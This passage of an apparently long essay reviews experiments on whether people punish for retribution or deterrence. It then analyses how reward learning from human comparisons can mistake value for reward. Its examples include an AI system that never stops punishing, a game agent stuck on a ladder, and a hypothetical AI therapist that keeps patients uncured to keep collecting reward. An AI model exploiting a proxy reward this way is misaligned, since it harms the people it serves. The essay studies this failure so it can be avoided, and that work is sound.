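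| Motive | Open | Hidden | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spite or dislike of inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In hidden games, punishers who had been the trustee's victims punished unfair returns more often than fair ones (Cohen's d = 0.61, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large). The effect was larger in open games (d = 1.08). Victims also spent more on punishment in open games, especially if the trustee had sent back nothing. In hidden games they punished a trustee's own decision more than an identical decision by the computer, so spite and dislike of inequality can't fully explain what they did. When the bystander was the victim, the pattern was similar but weaker. In hidden games, the difference between the amounts these punishers spent on unfair and fair returns was only borderline significant (p = .052).

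D should not punish in secret, but the men still did. R, the victim who wants retribution, and H, who follows a deterrence heuristic, should both punish as much in secret as in the open, but the men punished less in secret. Their behavior therefore fits a mixture of motives, or a rule of thumb that partly adjusts to the situation.

This reading assumes that deterrence requires the offender to know about the punishment, and that the punishers trusted the experimenters to keep it secret. The quiz showed that the punishers understood the secrecy rule, but they may still have doubted that the experimenters would follow it. Crockett and colleagues also point out that learning of a punishment may hurt the offender emotionally. If so, some of the extra punishment in open games could also be retribution, and the experiment would have underestimated that motive.

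### What the punishers said about themselves

After the games, the men rated on a 5-point scale how much various motives had influenced their decisions. Deterrence averaged 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Crockett and colleagues compared these ratings with behavior. They measured deterrence by how much more a man spent on open than on hidden punishment when a trustee returned nothing. They measured retribution by how much more he spent on hidden punishment when the trustee, rather than the computer, had decided to return nothing.

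Men who rated deterrence higher also showed more of it in their behavior (r = .417). Ratings of retribution were unrelated to retributive behavior (r = .017) and didn't predict anything else about how the men punished. These correlations seem to cover fewer than half of the punishers, since the p-values Crockett and colleagues report, .004 and .913, correspond to a sample of about 45. With so few people, a study would miss a true correlation of .3 about half the time.

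Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may lack insight into their retributive motives or be reluctant to admit them. The ratings would also make sense if some of the men were like H. She doesn't want retribution, so she would truthfully rate it low, and how much she punished in secret would depend on how firmly she followed her rule. A value learner that relied on the questionnaire would have to decide whether the men were hiding a wish for retribution or reporting their wishes correctly and acting on a mistake.

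Crockett and colleagues recount earlier research showing that people often justify punishment by its power to deter. But when people choose punishments in hypothetical cases, the severity of the crime influences them more than the likelihood of future crimes. R would choose the same way, but people could also be using severity as a rule of thumb for deterring the most harmful crimes.

### Wanting the offender to understand

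Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, ask the reader to imagine a colleague, Bob, who has repeatedly taken credit for your work. You are about to move to another state, and a negative review from you would reduce his bonus. Would you be satisfied if he never found out why his bonus was smaller? Many people presumably would not be, even though they will never work with him again.

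We can model a punisher with this wish, called M for message. She gains 2 units if the offender learns that he lost something because of what he did, and nothing if he doesn't learn this. If she loses 1 unit by punishing, she comes out 1 ahead in the open and 1 behind in secret. She therefore punishes 73% of the time in the open and 27% of the time in secret, just as D does. An observer who compares only open and secret punishment would conclude that she wants to deter, although she doesn't care what the offender does next.

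M would still want to explain herself to an offender who could never offend again, so her wish isn't deterrence. Molnar and colleagues mention stories such as *Hamlet* and *Gladiator*, in which avengers take great risks so that their enemies learn, just before dying, who is punishing them and why. M would also choose a small loss that the offender understands over a large one that he doesn't, so her wish isn't plain retribution either.

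Molnar and colleagues tested whether people would make that choice. They recruited 1,959 people online and matched most of them in pairs. Each pair had to adjust 50 sliders, for a fixed $1.50 per person. One partner, the allocator, divided the work but could assign only 40 or 45 sliders to the other, the recipient. The recipient didn't know about this restriction, so either division looked like a selfish decision. The recipient then learned that both of them would get a surprise bonus of $1, and could leave the allocator's bonus alone or cut it by 50 or 90 cents. None of these options cost the recipient anything.

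If the recipient chose the 90-cent cut, the allocator received 10 cents with no explanation. The message that came with the 50-cent cut differed between four groups of recipients. The analysis covers 805 recipients, about 200 in each group.

| Message with the 50-cent cut | Recipients who chose this cut |
|---|---|
| No message | 20% |
| The bonus has been reduced | 26% |
| It has been reduced because you were unfair | 41% |
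| Your partner reduced it because you were unfair | 34% |

More people chose the 50-cent cut when the allocator would be told the reason for it. Most of these additional people would otherwise have chosen the 90-cent cut, so they gave up 40 cents' worth of punishment so that the allocator would understand. The share who didn't punish at all hardly changed. Telling the allocator only that the bonus had been cut had no statistically significant effect, but a small effect could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

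A wish to make the allocator suffer more probably doesn't explain the reason's appeal, because the recipients expected it to add little suffering. On a scale from −100 (very bad) to 100 (very good), they expected the allocator to feel about −43 on hearing of the cut alone and −45 on hearing the reason as well. They might also have hoped to improve the allocator's future behavior, and recipients who expected such an improvement chose the 50-cent cut more often. When Molnar and colleagues controlled for this expectation, the effect of giving a reason fell from 15 percentage points to about 12, so deterrence seems to account for only about a sixth of the effect. It could account for more, because the recipients rated their expectations after choosing, and one slider rating is a rough measure of a person's hopes.

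Molnar and colleagues conclude that there is very little evidence for purely retributive preferences, which seems to contradict Crockett and colleagues. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of retribution. Molnar and colleagues define it as wanting the offender to feel suffering, whereas Crockett and colleagues include wanting to reduce his payoff even if he never notices. When neither of the possible cuts came with a message, 43% of recipients took 90 cents from an allocator who would never know. Molnar and colleagues attribute these cuts to a wish for a fair distribution of money. But if recipients thought the allocator deserved to lose the money, the cuts were retribution in the ordinary sense.

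The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, because it had no condition like the games in which a computer made the trustee's decisions. Someone who only wanted pay to match work would have made the same cut, since an allocator who adjusted 10 sliders and lost 90 cents still earned 16 cents per slider, compared with about 6 cents for a recipient who adjusted 40.

Some punishers don't want to explain themselves. In a hypothetical version with 194 participants, people could combine any reduction of the bonus with any message or none. Of the 169 who reduced it, 63% chose a message that gave the reason. But 23% of those who took the whole bonus sent no message, and one of them wrote that the other person didn't deserve an explanation.

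### Punishment that comes too late to deter

Another way to prevent deterrence is to let offenders learn of the punishment only after they have acted. Tan and Xiao (2018), in *Third-Party Punishment*, used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting. If both cooperated, each earned 30 tokens, and if both defected, each earned 20. If only one defected, the defector earned 40 and the other player earned 15. Either player could then propose to punish the other at a cost of 5 tokens. A third party, who gained and lost nothing by the decision, chose whether to approve the proposal and how many tokens to take away.

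Some third parties knew that the players would see their decisions before the game, when the threat of punishment could still deter. Others knew that the players would see them only afterwards. Tan and Xiao assume that people who punish only for retribution, or for both motives, will approve punishment at either time. They also assume that people who punish only to deter will approve it only when the players can see it beforehand. If the mix of people is the same in both treatments, then

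approval rate before − approval rate after = share who punish only to deter.

Individuals approved punishing defectors 59% of the time when players would see the decision before the game and 57% when they would see it after, so hardly any of them punished only to deter. Tan and Xiao also let groups of three decide together after chatting online. The groups approved punishment 43% of the time when players would see the decision before the game and 24% when they would see it after (p = .06, one-sided). The difference was clearer for proposals by players who had cooperated, at 57% and 34% (p = .04).

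Tan and Xiao's own equation implies that people who want only to deter are less dominant in the groups than the paper concludes. If 43% of groups approve punishment when it can deter and 24% approve it when it can't, then more than half of the approving groups have some other motive. The approval rates are averages over several decisions, so they measure the shares of different motives only roughly, and each treatment had only about 30 groups.

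A group's decision may also be poor evidence of what its members want. When groups discussed how to punish a defector whose partner had cooperated, the first suggestion averaged about 27 tokens if the players would see the decision beforehand and 17.5 if they wouldn't. Tan and Xiao suspect that members suggested what they thought the others would find acceptable. If so, a system that learned from juries or committees might learn which punishments people are willing to defend in front of others rather than which ones they want.

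Varying the timing of punishment can separate M from D, which hiding it can't do. In Tan and Xiao's game, offenders always learned of the punishment eventually, so M would approve it at either time, but D would approve it only beforehand. Individuals treated the two times much the same, while the punishers of Crockett and colleagues cared whether the trustee would find out. Both results would make sense if people mainly wanted the offender to know that he had done wrong. The extra punishment in open games would then not be evidence of deterrence.

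But the two experiments had different players and rules, and Tan and Xiao's third parties paid nothing to punish. A late punishment can also deter offenses outside the laboratory, because a defector who loses his earnings may treat other people better later. A third party who thought of this would approve punishment at either time, even if she only wanted to deter.

The effect of a punishment also does not reveal the punisher's aim. When groups set the punishments, 25% of players cooperated whether or not they saw the decisions in advance. When individuals set them, the rates were 31% and 32%. Tan and Xiao explain that most third parties, including those who seemed to want deterrence, set punishments too low to make defection unprofitable.

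### Telling a bystander

Punishment can also deter people who only hear about it. *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children* (Twardawski and Hilbig, 2020) tested for the motive to deter others in this way among 238 German pupils aged 9 to 12. Each pupil imagined a chatroom in which one child shared ten piggy banks, containing unknown numbers of coins, with another. The pupil had ten coins and could spend them to take away twice as many from the child who shared the piggy banks.

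In the first round, this child gave away half the piggy banks but was lucky and ended up with 24 coins, while the other got 6. In the later rounds, he gave away only two piggy banks, and the result was again 24 coins and 6. The pupils played the rounds in the order shown in the table.

| Round | Division of piggy banks | Who learns of the punishment | Average coins spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fair | Nobody | 4.55 |
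| 2 | Unfair | Nobody | 5.10 |
| 3 | Unfair | The offender | 6.18 |
| 4 | Unfair | A bystander | 6.38 |

Twardawski and Hilbig conclude that children punish for retribution and to deter both the offender and others. All the differences behind this conclusion are statistically significant, but the one that supports retribution is small, since unfairness added about half a coin to what the children spent. They spent 4.55 coins on a child who had been fair and lucky, so most of their spending in the second round may have been an attempt to even out the coins.

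The fourth round provides information that the adult experiments don't. The children spent more on punishment in this round than when nobody would know about it. A wish to deter the bystander can explain the increase, but a wish to hurt the offender's feelings or make him understand can't, because he never learned of the punishment. However, Twardawski and Hilbig used a fixed order of rounds to keep the game simple, and average punishment rose from each round to the next, so the children may simply have become more willing to punish as they went along. Nobody won or lost real coins, and the researchers didn't test whether the children understood the game because they didn't want the classroom session to feel like an exam.

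We can compare the three kinds of change in these experiments with each model's predictions. R, D, M and H are as defined above, and D here describes someone who wants to prevent further wrongs by anyone but considers only the game itself.

| Does this change increase punishment? | R | D | M | H | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offender learns of it | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in adults and children |
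| Players see it before they act instead of after | No | Yes | No | No | Not with individuals, probably with groups |
| A bystander learns of it, but the offender doesn't | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, in children |

The columns for R and H are identical. Experiments of this kind can show that people have other motives as well, but R and H could each explain any punishment that remains when it can't deter or convey a message.

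### A mind made for small groups

H is more plausible if people have a reason to rely on deterrence even in a game whose rules exclude it. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) offer one in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*. Humans evolved in groups of tens or at most hundreds of people, where you would probably meet the same person again. If he mistreated someone in front of you, he might mistreat you or your family next. Punishing him could prevent this, while letting it pass might look like fear. Truly anonymous encounters were too rare to influence how the mind evolved, so people in a laboratory still respond to mistreatment as if the offender might mistreat them next.

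Krasnow and colleagues call this the deterrence hypothesis. The rival social-benefits hypothesis holds that people evolved to punish on behalf of strangers because this helps society function, even if the punisher gains nothing. Unlike its rival, the deterrence hypothesis predicts that people who treat one person badly will also care less about others, that onlookers will expect this, and that onlookers' expectations about how they themselves would be treated will predict how much they punish.

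In the first study, with 119 participants, a dictator divided $10 between himself and a recipient. A punisher could then spend up to $5, and each dollar spent removed 20% of what the dictator had kept. Dictators also made choices such as whether to keep $10 or give another person $20, which measured how much they valued that person. Punishers guessed these choices and earned 25 cents for each correct guess.

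All three predictions held. Dictators who gave less to the recipient also valued the punisher less (r = .43). Punishers expected a dictator to treat them just as he had treated the recipient, and they punished him more when they expected him to value them less.

In the second study, which had 395 participants, some punishers learned how the dictator had treated them. If a punisher knew only how he had treated two strangers, the treatment of both influenced how much she punished. If she knew how he had treated her and one stranger, her own treatment had seven times as large an effect as the stranger's, and the effect of the stranger's treatment was no longer statistically significant. According to Krasnow and colleagues, this also counts against the idea that people punish mainly to look fair, since someone who had been treated well could best show her fairness by punishing on a stranger's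 behalf.

These results are good evidence against the social-benefits hypothesis, but they barely favor H over R. Someone who wants retribution may want it more when she is the victim. In the experiment by Crockett and colleagues, victims spent more than third parties on hidden punishment of trustees who deliberately sent back nothing. Krasnow and colleagues did not vary whether the dictator would learn of the punishment, so they have no direct evidence about what people do when deterrence is impossible.

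The punishers expected stingy dictators to value them less, and they were right, so this expectation does not show the mistake that defines H either. H's mistake is to expect that punishing somebody will prevent something when it won't, and Krasnow and colleagues did not measure that expectation.

One of their own comparisons fits R better. They note that a man may feel aroused by a woman he knows is using contraception, although arousal evolved to promote reproduction. He usually wants sex for its own sake, just as Alice doesn't eat ice cream for its calories. If punishment works the same way, people who punish in anonymous games are like R.

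### Putting pressure on the heuristic

Hidden punishment rules out D as a complete explanation, but not H, who never works out what a punishment will achieve. To test H, experimenters have to give her a reason or a chance to correct her estimate and then see whether she stops punishing.

**Explicit instruction.** An experimenter could remind people before every decision that the offender will never know, and ask them what they expect the punishment to prevent. If they answer "nothing" and punish anyway, H remains possible only as an estimate they aren't aware of. An experiment by Molnar and colleagues already provides some evidence of this kind. Recipients did not, on average, expect the silent 90-cent cut to improve the allocator's behavior, yet it was the most popular choice when neither cut came with a message. The averages include recipients who chose something else, so a minority of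 severe punishers may have expected it to work.

If instruction reduced hidden punishment, this would support H, but not conclusively. People who hear repeatedly that their punishment is pointless may conclude that the experimenter disapproves of it and stop for that reason. To check this, researchers could give a similar reminder about something irrelevant to deterrence and see whether punishment falls just as much.

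**Practice and feedback.** A rule of thumb that people learned from experience should weaken when experience contradicts it. The punishers in Crockett and colleagues' study got plenty of practice over 54 games, but each game involved different people, and the punishers weren't shown whether punishment had changed anybody. A better test would let people punish in secret many times and show them, after each round, that the offenders they had punished behaved no better than the others. H's estimate should fall from 2 toward 0, and her hidden punishment should fall from 73% toward 27%. R would have no reason to change, unless she grew tired of punishing.

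In *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*, groups of four played a game in which each player could contribute up to €4 to a common fund and then pay to punish others. Of the 203 players analyzed, 87 knew they would later hear whether the others regretted their contributions and what they would contribute next time. The remaining 116 knew they wouldn't. Expecting this feedback did not increase punishment.

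The study treats such an increase as a sign that people punish for the sake of its consequences. But D wants the offender to behave better whether or not she hears about it, so she has no reason to punish more when she expects a report. We can therefore learn little about D from the result, and nothing about H. The result contrasts with earlier findings by Funk and colleagues (2014), in which people were more satisfied with a punishment if they learned that the offender had changed. People's motives for punishing may differ from what satisfies them afterward.

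Making punishment more expensive reduces it under every model, so a fall in hidden punishment alone doesn't show which model is right. Raising the price can help if it makes H stop and think. She would then find that her usual estimate of 2 is correct for open punishment but that hidden punishment is worth nothing. As a result, raising the price from 1 unit to 2 would reduce her hidden punishment much more than her open punishment.

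| Model | Price 1: open | Price 1: hidden | Price 2: open | Price 2: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 73% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 73% | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| H, if a price of 2 makes her check | 73% | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| H, if she never checks | 73% | 73% | 50% | 50% |

Punishers paid little or nothing in these experiments. Molnar and colleagues' recipients and Tan and Xiao's third parties paid nothing, and the children paid in imaginary coins. The men in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues could lose real money, but only one game in 54 counted, so a franc spent on punishment cost them less than 2 centimes on average. If people rely on rules of thumb when little is at stake, H would have hardly any reason to check when punishment costs this little.

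These tests would not distinguish R from an H who never checks her estimate, whatever she hears, sees or has to pay. Her estimate would stay at 2 in every experiment, as R's satisfaction does. The more corrections failed to change it, the less it would resemble a belief about what punishment prevents, and the harder it would be to explain why a value learner should treat it as a mistake.

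## Fitting a reward function without turning means into ends

H, who punishes by a rule of thumb, looks like R because her choices don't reveal her mistake. A common way of fitting a reward function to people's choices can make D look like R too, even though D makes no mistake. The method leaves out what a person expects to happen later, so it can assign the value of everything D hopes to achieve by punishing to the punishment itself.

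### Learning rewards from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this method popular in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems for tasks that people can judge but can't easily demonstrate, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. A person watches two clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The logistic rule gives each pick a probability P, with the difference between the two clips' total fitted rewards in place of the net gain from punishing. The learner adjusts the reward function to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log P over the picks. Christiano and colleagues also allow a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes slip even when one clip is obviously better.

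The fitted function then becomes the system's goal. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system to collect as much of the fitted reward as it can, and the system's new behavior supplies new clips for people to compare. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. The fitted function has to replace their judgment in the rest, and training will push the system toward any situation that the function overrates.

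### Why the fit can return value instead of reward

A person who compares two clips usually cares about what happens after they end. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a chess player whose only goal is to win. She will often pick the clip in which her opponent loses his queen, because she expects a win to follow. A learner that only adds up rewards within the clip will treat capturing queens as one of her goals.

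For *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected 1,812 comparisons between pairs of clips from 50 people who had learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favor the clip that did more for the van's prospects (rank correlations of at least 0.3).

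Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which adds the value of the last state to the rewards along the way:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T).

The value V of a state is the total reward the person expects from that point on. For D, a clip that ends just after she punishes an offender openly scores −1 − 3 = −4, and one that ends just after she lets him go scores 0 − 5 = −5. A learner that ignores V can fit this difference only by giving punishment itself a net reward of 1, which is model R.

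Marklund and colleagues prove that the reward function a learner fits can turn out to be the value function, apart from a constant. Their theorem assumes that people choose by bootstrapped return, that the learner has unlimited data, that each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain.

Both clips start in the same state, so the reward there cancels and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the clips' end states. The starting state also cancels in the learner's model, leaving the difference in fitted reward between the same two end states. The best fit makes the two differences equal. Longer clips also contain rewards along the way, so fitting to them gives a mixture of reward and value.

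### A system that never stops punishing

Marklund and colleagues describe a small environment in which such a mixture leads to the worst possible outcome, even though rewarding a system for reaching the situations a person would try to reach might seem harmless or even helpful. They call its three states the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, which we can relabel as ordinary life, punishing and lasting security. These labels make the mechanism easier to follow, but they aren't evidence that real punishment has this structure.

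Ordinary life has a reward of 0. A system that looks for an opportunity to punish finds one with probability ε at each step. Punishing has a reward of −1, and the system can keep punishing or finish. Finishing brings security, whose reward, M, stands for all the benefits of being safe for a while. Ordinary life then resumes.

Let M be 20 and ε be 1/50. A full round takes 52 steps on average, 50 of them in ordinary life, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.37 per step. This is the best the system can do. Now suppose the learner gets one number wrong, giving punishing a reward of 1 instead of −1. This fitted reward is a proxy for the true one.

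| What the system does | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes, finishes, and starts again | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Never punishes | 0 | 0 |
| Never stops punishing | 1 | −1 |

A system that maximizes the proxy will never stop punishing, and the person it serves would be better off if it did nothing. Security still earns 20 times as much proxy reward as punishing, but after each moment of security the system must wait about 50 unrewarded steps before it can punish again. A proxy reward above about 0.39 for punishing is enough to keep the system punishing.

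Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error conflation. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The positive number c and the constant k only change the units. V is the value under the best policy. Since the process never ends, V counts only how far rewards exceed or fall short of the average of 0.37. If we set the value of ordinary life to 0, punishing has a value of about 18.3 and security about 19.6. Punishing is valuable because security is one step away, so even a small share of V outweighs its cost. The proxy in the table has a β of about 0.10, and the best policy under the proxy changes at about 0.07.

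The theorem about slight conflation shows that, for any minimum degree of conflation, the optimizer ends up with an average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In a given environment, a small enough β does no harm, but for any β there is an environment where it is disastrous. For a β of 0.1, the cautious bounds in the proof would require M to be above 900, but direct calculation shows that an M of 20 is enough.

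If the learner compares only single steps, as in the theorem about reward learning, the conditions are much weaker. The fitted reward is then the value function, and the optimizer never stops punishing for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²).

With ε at 1/50, M has to exceed only 1.02. Security needs to be worth barely more than the punishment costs.

Longer clips might help, but more comparisons of this kind wouldn't, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. Suppose a person compares a clip of continuous punishing with an equally long clip of ordinary life. Each step of punishing counts against the first clip, but she values that clip's last state at 18.3 because she imagines the punishing is about to end. She will therefore tend to pick punishing if the clips are shorter than about 18 steps, and ordinary life if they are longer. Christiano and colleagues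 report that collecting new comparisons during training keeps a system from exploiting weaknesses in the fitted reward. In this environment, the new clips would have to be long enough for her to see that the punishing isn't going to end.

Marklund and colleagues prove their severe results only for this one environment and leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect few learned reward functions to be the exact mixture of reward and value that their definition requires. However, they identify two properties that make an environment dangerous: states with high reward that the system can't visit often, and states with high value but low reward that it can.

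Some video games have both properties. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, in which a system learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a fitted reward function. To finish the level, it had to use a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the fitted function rewarded it for being close to success. The failure can therefore happen outside a three-state example, but we can't infer from this case how often it would happen when a system learns about people's motives.

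### Judging decisions by regret

Knox and colleagues propose a different model of how people compare clips. They define the regret of a decision as the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken, and the regret of a clip as the sum over its decisions. Under the logistic rule, people are more likely to prefer the clip with less regret. In one example, a car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, since only the second contains any damage, but the second has less regret because its driver did the right thing.

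The regret model predicted people's choices in the van experiment somewhat better than summed reward did. On average, it gave the option people chose a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported prediction losses.) Every move in this game had only one possible result, so a clip's regret was the value of its first state minus its bootstrapped return. For two clips with the same first state, regret and bootstrapped return therefore predict the same choice. The experiment is evidence against summed reward, but it doesn't tell us much about whether regret or bootstrapped return is the right alternative.

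Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the reward function, while comparisons based on summed reward may not. One reason is that adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy. For example, if each step toward a goal earns +1 instead of −1, the best policy is never to reach the goal.

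However, they use "identify" to mean that the learner finds some reward function with the same best policies as the true one. That isn't enough to separate retribution from deterrence. When punishment is open, refraining has a regret of 1 for both R and D, so regret-based comparisons can't distinguish them.

The model also assumes that people recognize the best decision when they see it. H doesn't recognize it when punishment is secret, so a regret-based learner would also mistake her for R. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the same objection with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. If a person wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, she will approve of moving left. A regret-based learner with an accurate model of the grid will conclude that she values the left edge.

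### Mistaking regret for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, ask what happens if people compare clips by regret but the learner assumes they compare them by summed reward. The fitted function is then an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is the negative of regret. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any other.

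An exact advantage function is safe to use as a reward because potential shaping produces it when the potential is the value function, and potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. In the punishing example, finishing has an advantage of 0 and continuing has an advantage of about −1.37, so a system that maximized this reward would finish. The system is penalized for failing to make use of a good position, whereas using value as the reward would reward it just for being in one.

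Estimates are less safe. Suppose the learner overrates both actions by 1.5, giving finishing 1.5 and continuing 0.13. A system that takes the action with the higher number will still finish. But a system that maximizes the total over time will continue, because it can earn 0.13 at every step, whereas finishing earns 1.5 only once in 52 steps, or about 0.03 per step. Knox and colleagues show in their later paper that the two uses differ only if the highest estimate in some state isn't 0, and that the damage depends on how much reward the system can collect by repeating a loop. They recommend taking the action with the highest estimated advantage without optimizing further.

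They apply this analysis to language models such as ChatGPT. Developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of replies and then train the model to give replies that score highly, treating each reply as the whole task. They interpret the score as an estimate of advantage, which holds only if the raters judged replies by regret. In that case, choosing the reply with the highest score is right, even though one reply in a conversation affects the next.

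Adding up such scores over a long conversation could bring the loop back. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its developers fitted its reward function to choices between therapy transcripts. The function rewards the therapist for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, which is a step toward a cure. A cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, so the therapist keeps repeating the one-minute exercise. A system rewarded for each step in an offender's reform would have the same reason not to let him complete it.

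### Comparing histories that end alike

Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting the reward function and the value function together, so that the value function, rather than the reward function, can account for what a person expects to happen next. They prove that this recovers her goals if some reward function expresses her preferences over complete futures and her choices between clips match those preferences when each clip continues as she imagines it will. She must also imagine that no clip affects the long-run course of events, but the proof doesn't require what she imagines to be true.

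The test used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered nearly the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. The simulated people followed the assumed model of choice exactly, which real people won't do.

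The learner needed fewer comparisons when both clips ended in the same state. The value of that state then cancels, and only the rewards along the way can explain the choice. For punishment, this suggests a test that we can't run by observing the victim's actions. Suppose she compares two histories that both end with the offender leaving the country for good without having offended again. In one she punished him openly, and in the other she let him go. We can ask which history she would rather have had, or which decision was better when she made it.

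| Model | Picks the history with punishment, if asked which she would rather have had | Picks it, if asked which decision was better |
|---|---|---|
| R | 73% | 73% |
| D | 27% | 73% |
| H, if her rule is about what will happen next | 27% | 73% |
| H, if she credits every punishment with 2 | 73% | 73% |

D punished to prevent another offense. Once she knows that none would have happened anyway, she can see that punishing only lowered her reward by 1. R would still rather have punished the offender. Open punishment can't separate R from D while the future is uncertain, but it can once both histories are complete. Marklund and Van Roy point out that inverse reinforcement learning usually uses only what people do, whereas a person watching a clip also sees how things turned out.

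The test depends on whether the victim judges decisions or outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. If D judges decisions when she was meant to judge outcomes, her answers will look like R's. The histories also have to show everything she cares about. If she cares whether the offender felt remorse and the clips don't show it, she will have to guess, and the learner may treat her guess as part of the reward.

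H's choice depends on whether her rule also applies to the past. If it is only a belief about the future, it no longer applies once she knows the outcome, and she chooses like D. A learner could then tell her from R, which it can't do by watching her punish. But people sometimes defend a punishment as necessary even after learning that it made no difference. A victim who does this may want retribution, or she may be applying her rule to the past too.

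## Adding assumptions about how people choose

The men in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues punished less in secret than in the open. This fits either a mixture of motives or a rule of thumb that partly adjusts to secrecy. A value learner can't choose between these explanations without an assumption about the planner. We can extend the earlier models slightly to see how much each assumption contributes.

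Let s be the satisfaction a victim gets from the punishment itself, and b the value she gives to its usual deterrent effect. Let q, between 0 and 1, measure how far she adjusts when punishment can't deter. If q is 1, she counts none of b when she punishes in secret, and if q is 0, she counts all of it. Punishing costs her 1 unit, so the net gains she acts on are

open: s + b − 1

hidden: s + b(1 − q) − 1.

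R, who wants retribution, has an s of 2 and a b of 0. D and H both have an s of 0 and a b of 2, but D adjusts fully and H doesn't adjust at all.

As before, the logistic rule lets a learner calculate these net gains from how often a victim punishes. A victim who punishes 73% of the time in the open and 50% of the time in secret has net gains of 1 and 0, so s + b = 2 and bq = 1. These two equations have three unknowns. Once we choose q, b is 1/q and s is 2 − 1/q.

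| q | b | s | True net gain from a secret punishment that costs 1 | True net gain if it costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.6 |

If q is 0.5, she wants only to deter, and her habit adjusts halfway. If q is 1, she values retribution and deterrence equally and makes no systematic mistake. Our earlier conclusion that she had both motives assumed a q of 1. If q were below 0.5, s would be negative, meaning that she dislikes making the offender suffer and does it only because she overestimates what it prevents.

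At a price of 1, an AI acting for her doesn't need to know which row is right, because she gains nothing from secret punishment in any of them. If b isn't negative, incomplete adjustment can only make secret punishment look better to her than it is. So if a victim punishes in secret no more than half the time, it isn't worth the price to her, whatever q is. But an AI may be able to punish at a much lower price than she can, for example by quietly moving a customer who cheated to the back of a queue. At a price of 0.4, it should punish if q is above 0.625 and refrain if q is below.

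More observation can't replace an assumption about q. If q were known to be 0.8, the learner could use 100 choices in each setting to estimate s at 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.26, and more choices would shrink the error toward 0. If q were known only to be between 0.5 and 1, s could be anything from 0 to 1, however many choices the learner observed. Partly secret punishments might not help either. If there is an even chance that the offender will find out, and the punisher adjusts half as much as she would for complete secrecy, her net gain is s + b − bq/2 − 1, so the learner can still work out only s + b and the product bq.

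### If every mistake is noise

Noisy rationality sets q to 1 because it allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. A learner that assumes it will infer that our victim gets 1 unit of retributive satisfaction. If her q is really 0.5, she gets none, and the learner has mistaken a habit for a desire.

The learner could not detect its mistake from the data, because it can adjust two numbers, s and b, to fit the two frequencies perfectly, whatever they are.

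In this example, an assumption that is nearly right does little harm. If q is 0.9, the true s is 0.89 and the learner infers 1. The harm may be greater in larger decision problems. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very slight error in the assumed model of choice can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. They also think that nobody will ever have a completely accurate model of human choice, so a method for learning what people want must tolerate some error to be useful.

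They define that tolerance as a distance, ε, between reward functions. An assumed model of choice is ε-robust to the true one if a learner that uses it always infers a reward function within ε of the person's own. Two reward functions are at distance 0 when they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate reject the more obvious measure, the numerical difference between the rewards, because a mere change of units can make it huge, and because two reward functions made up of tiny numbers can be numerically close yet rank every policy in opposite orders.

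By this standard, noisy rationality isn't robust to a victim like H, since it mistakes her for R.

### Measuring the habit somewhere else

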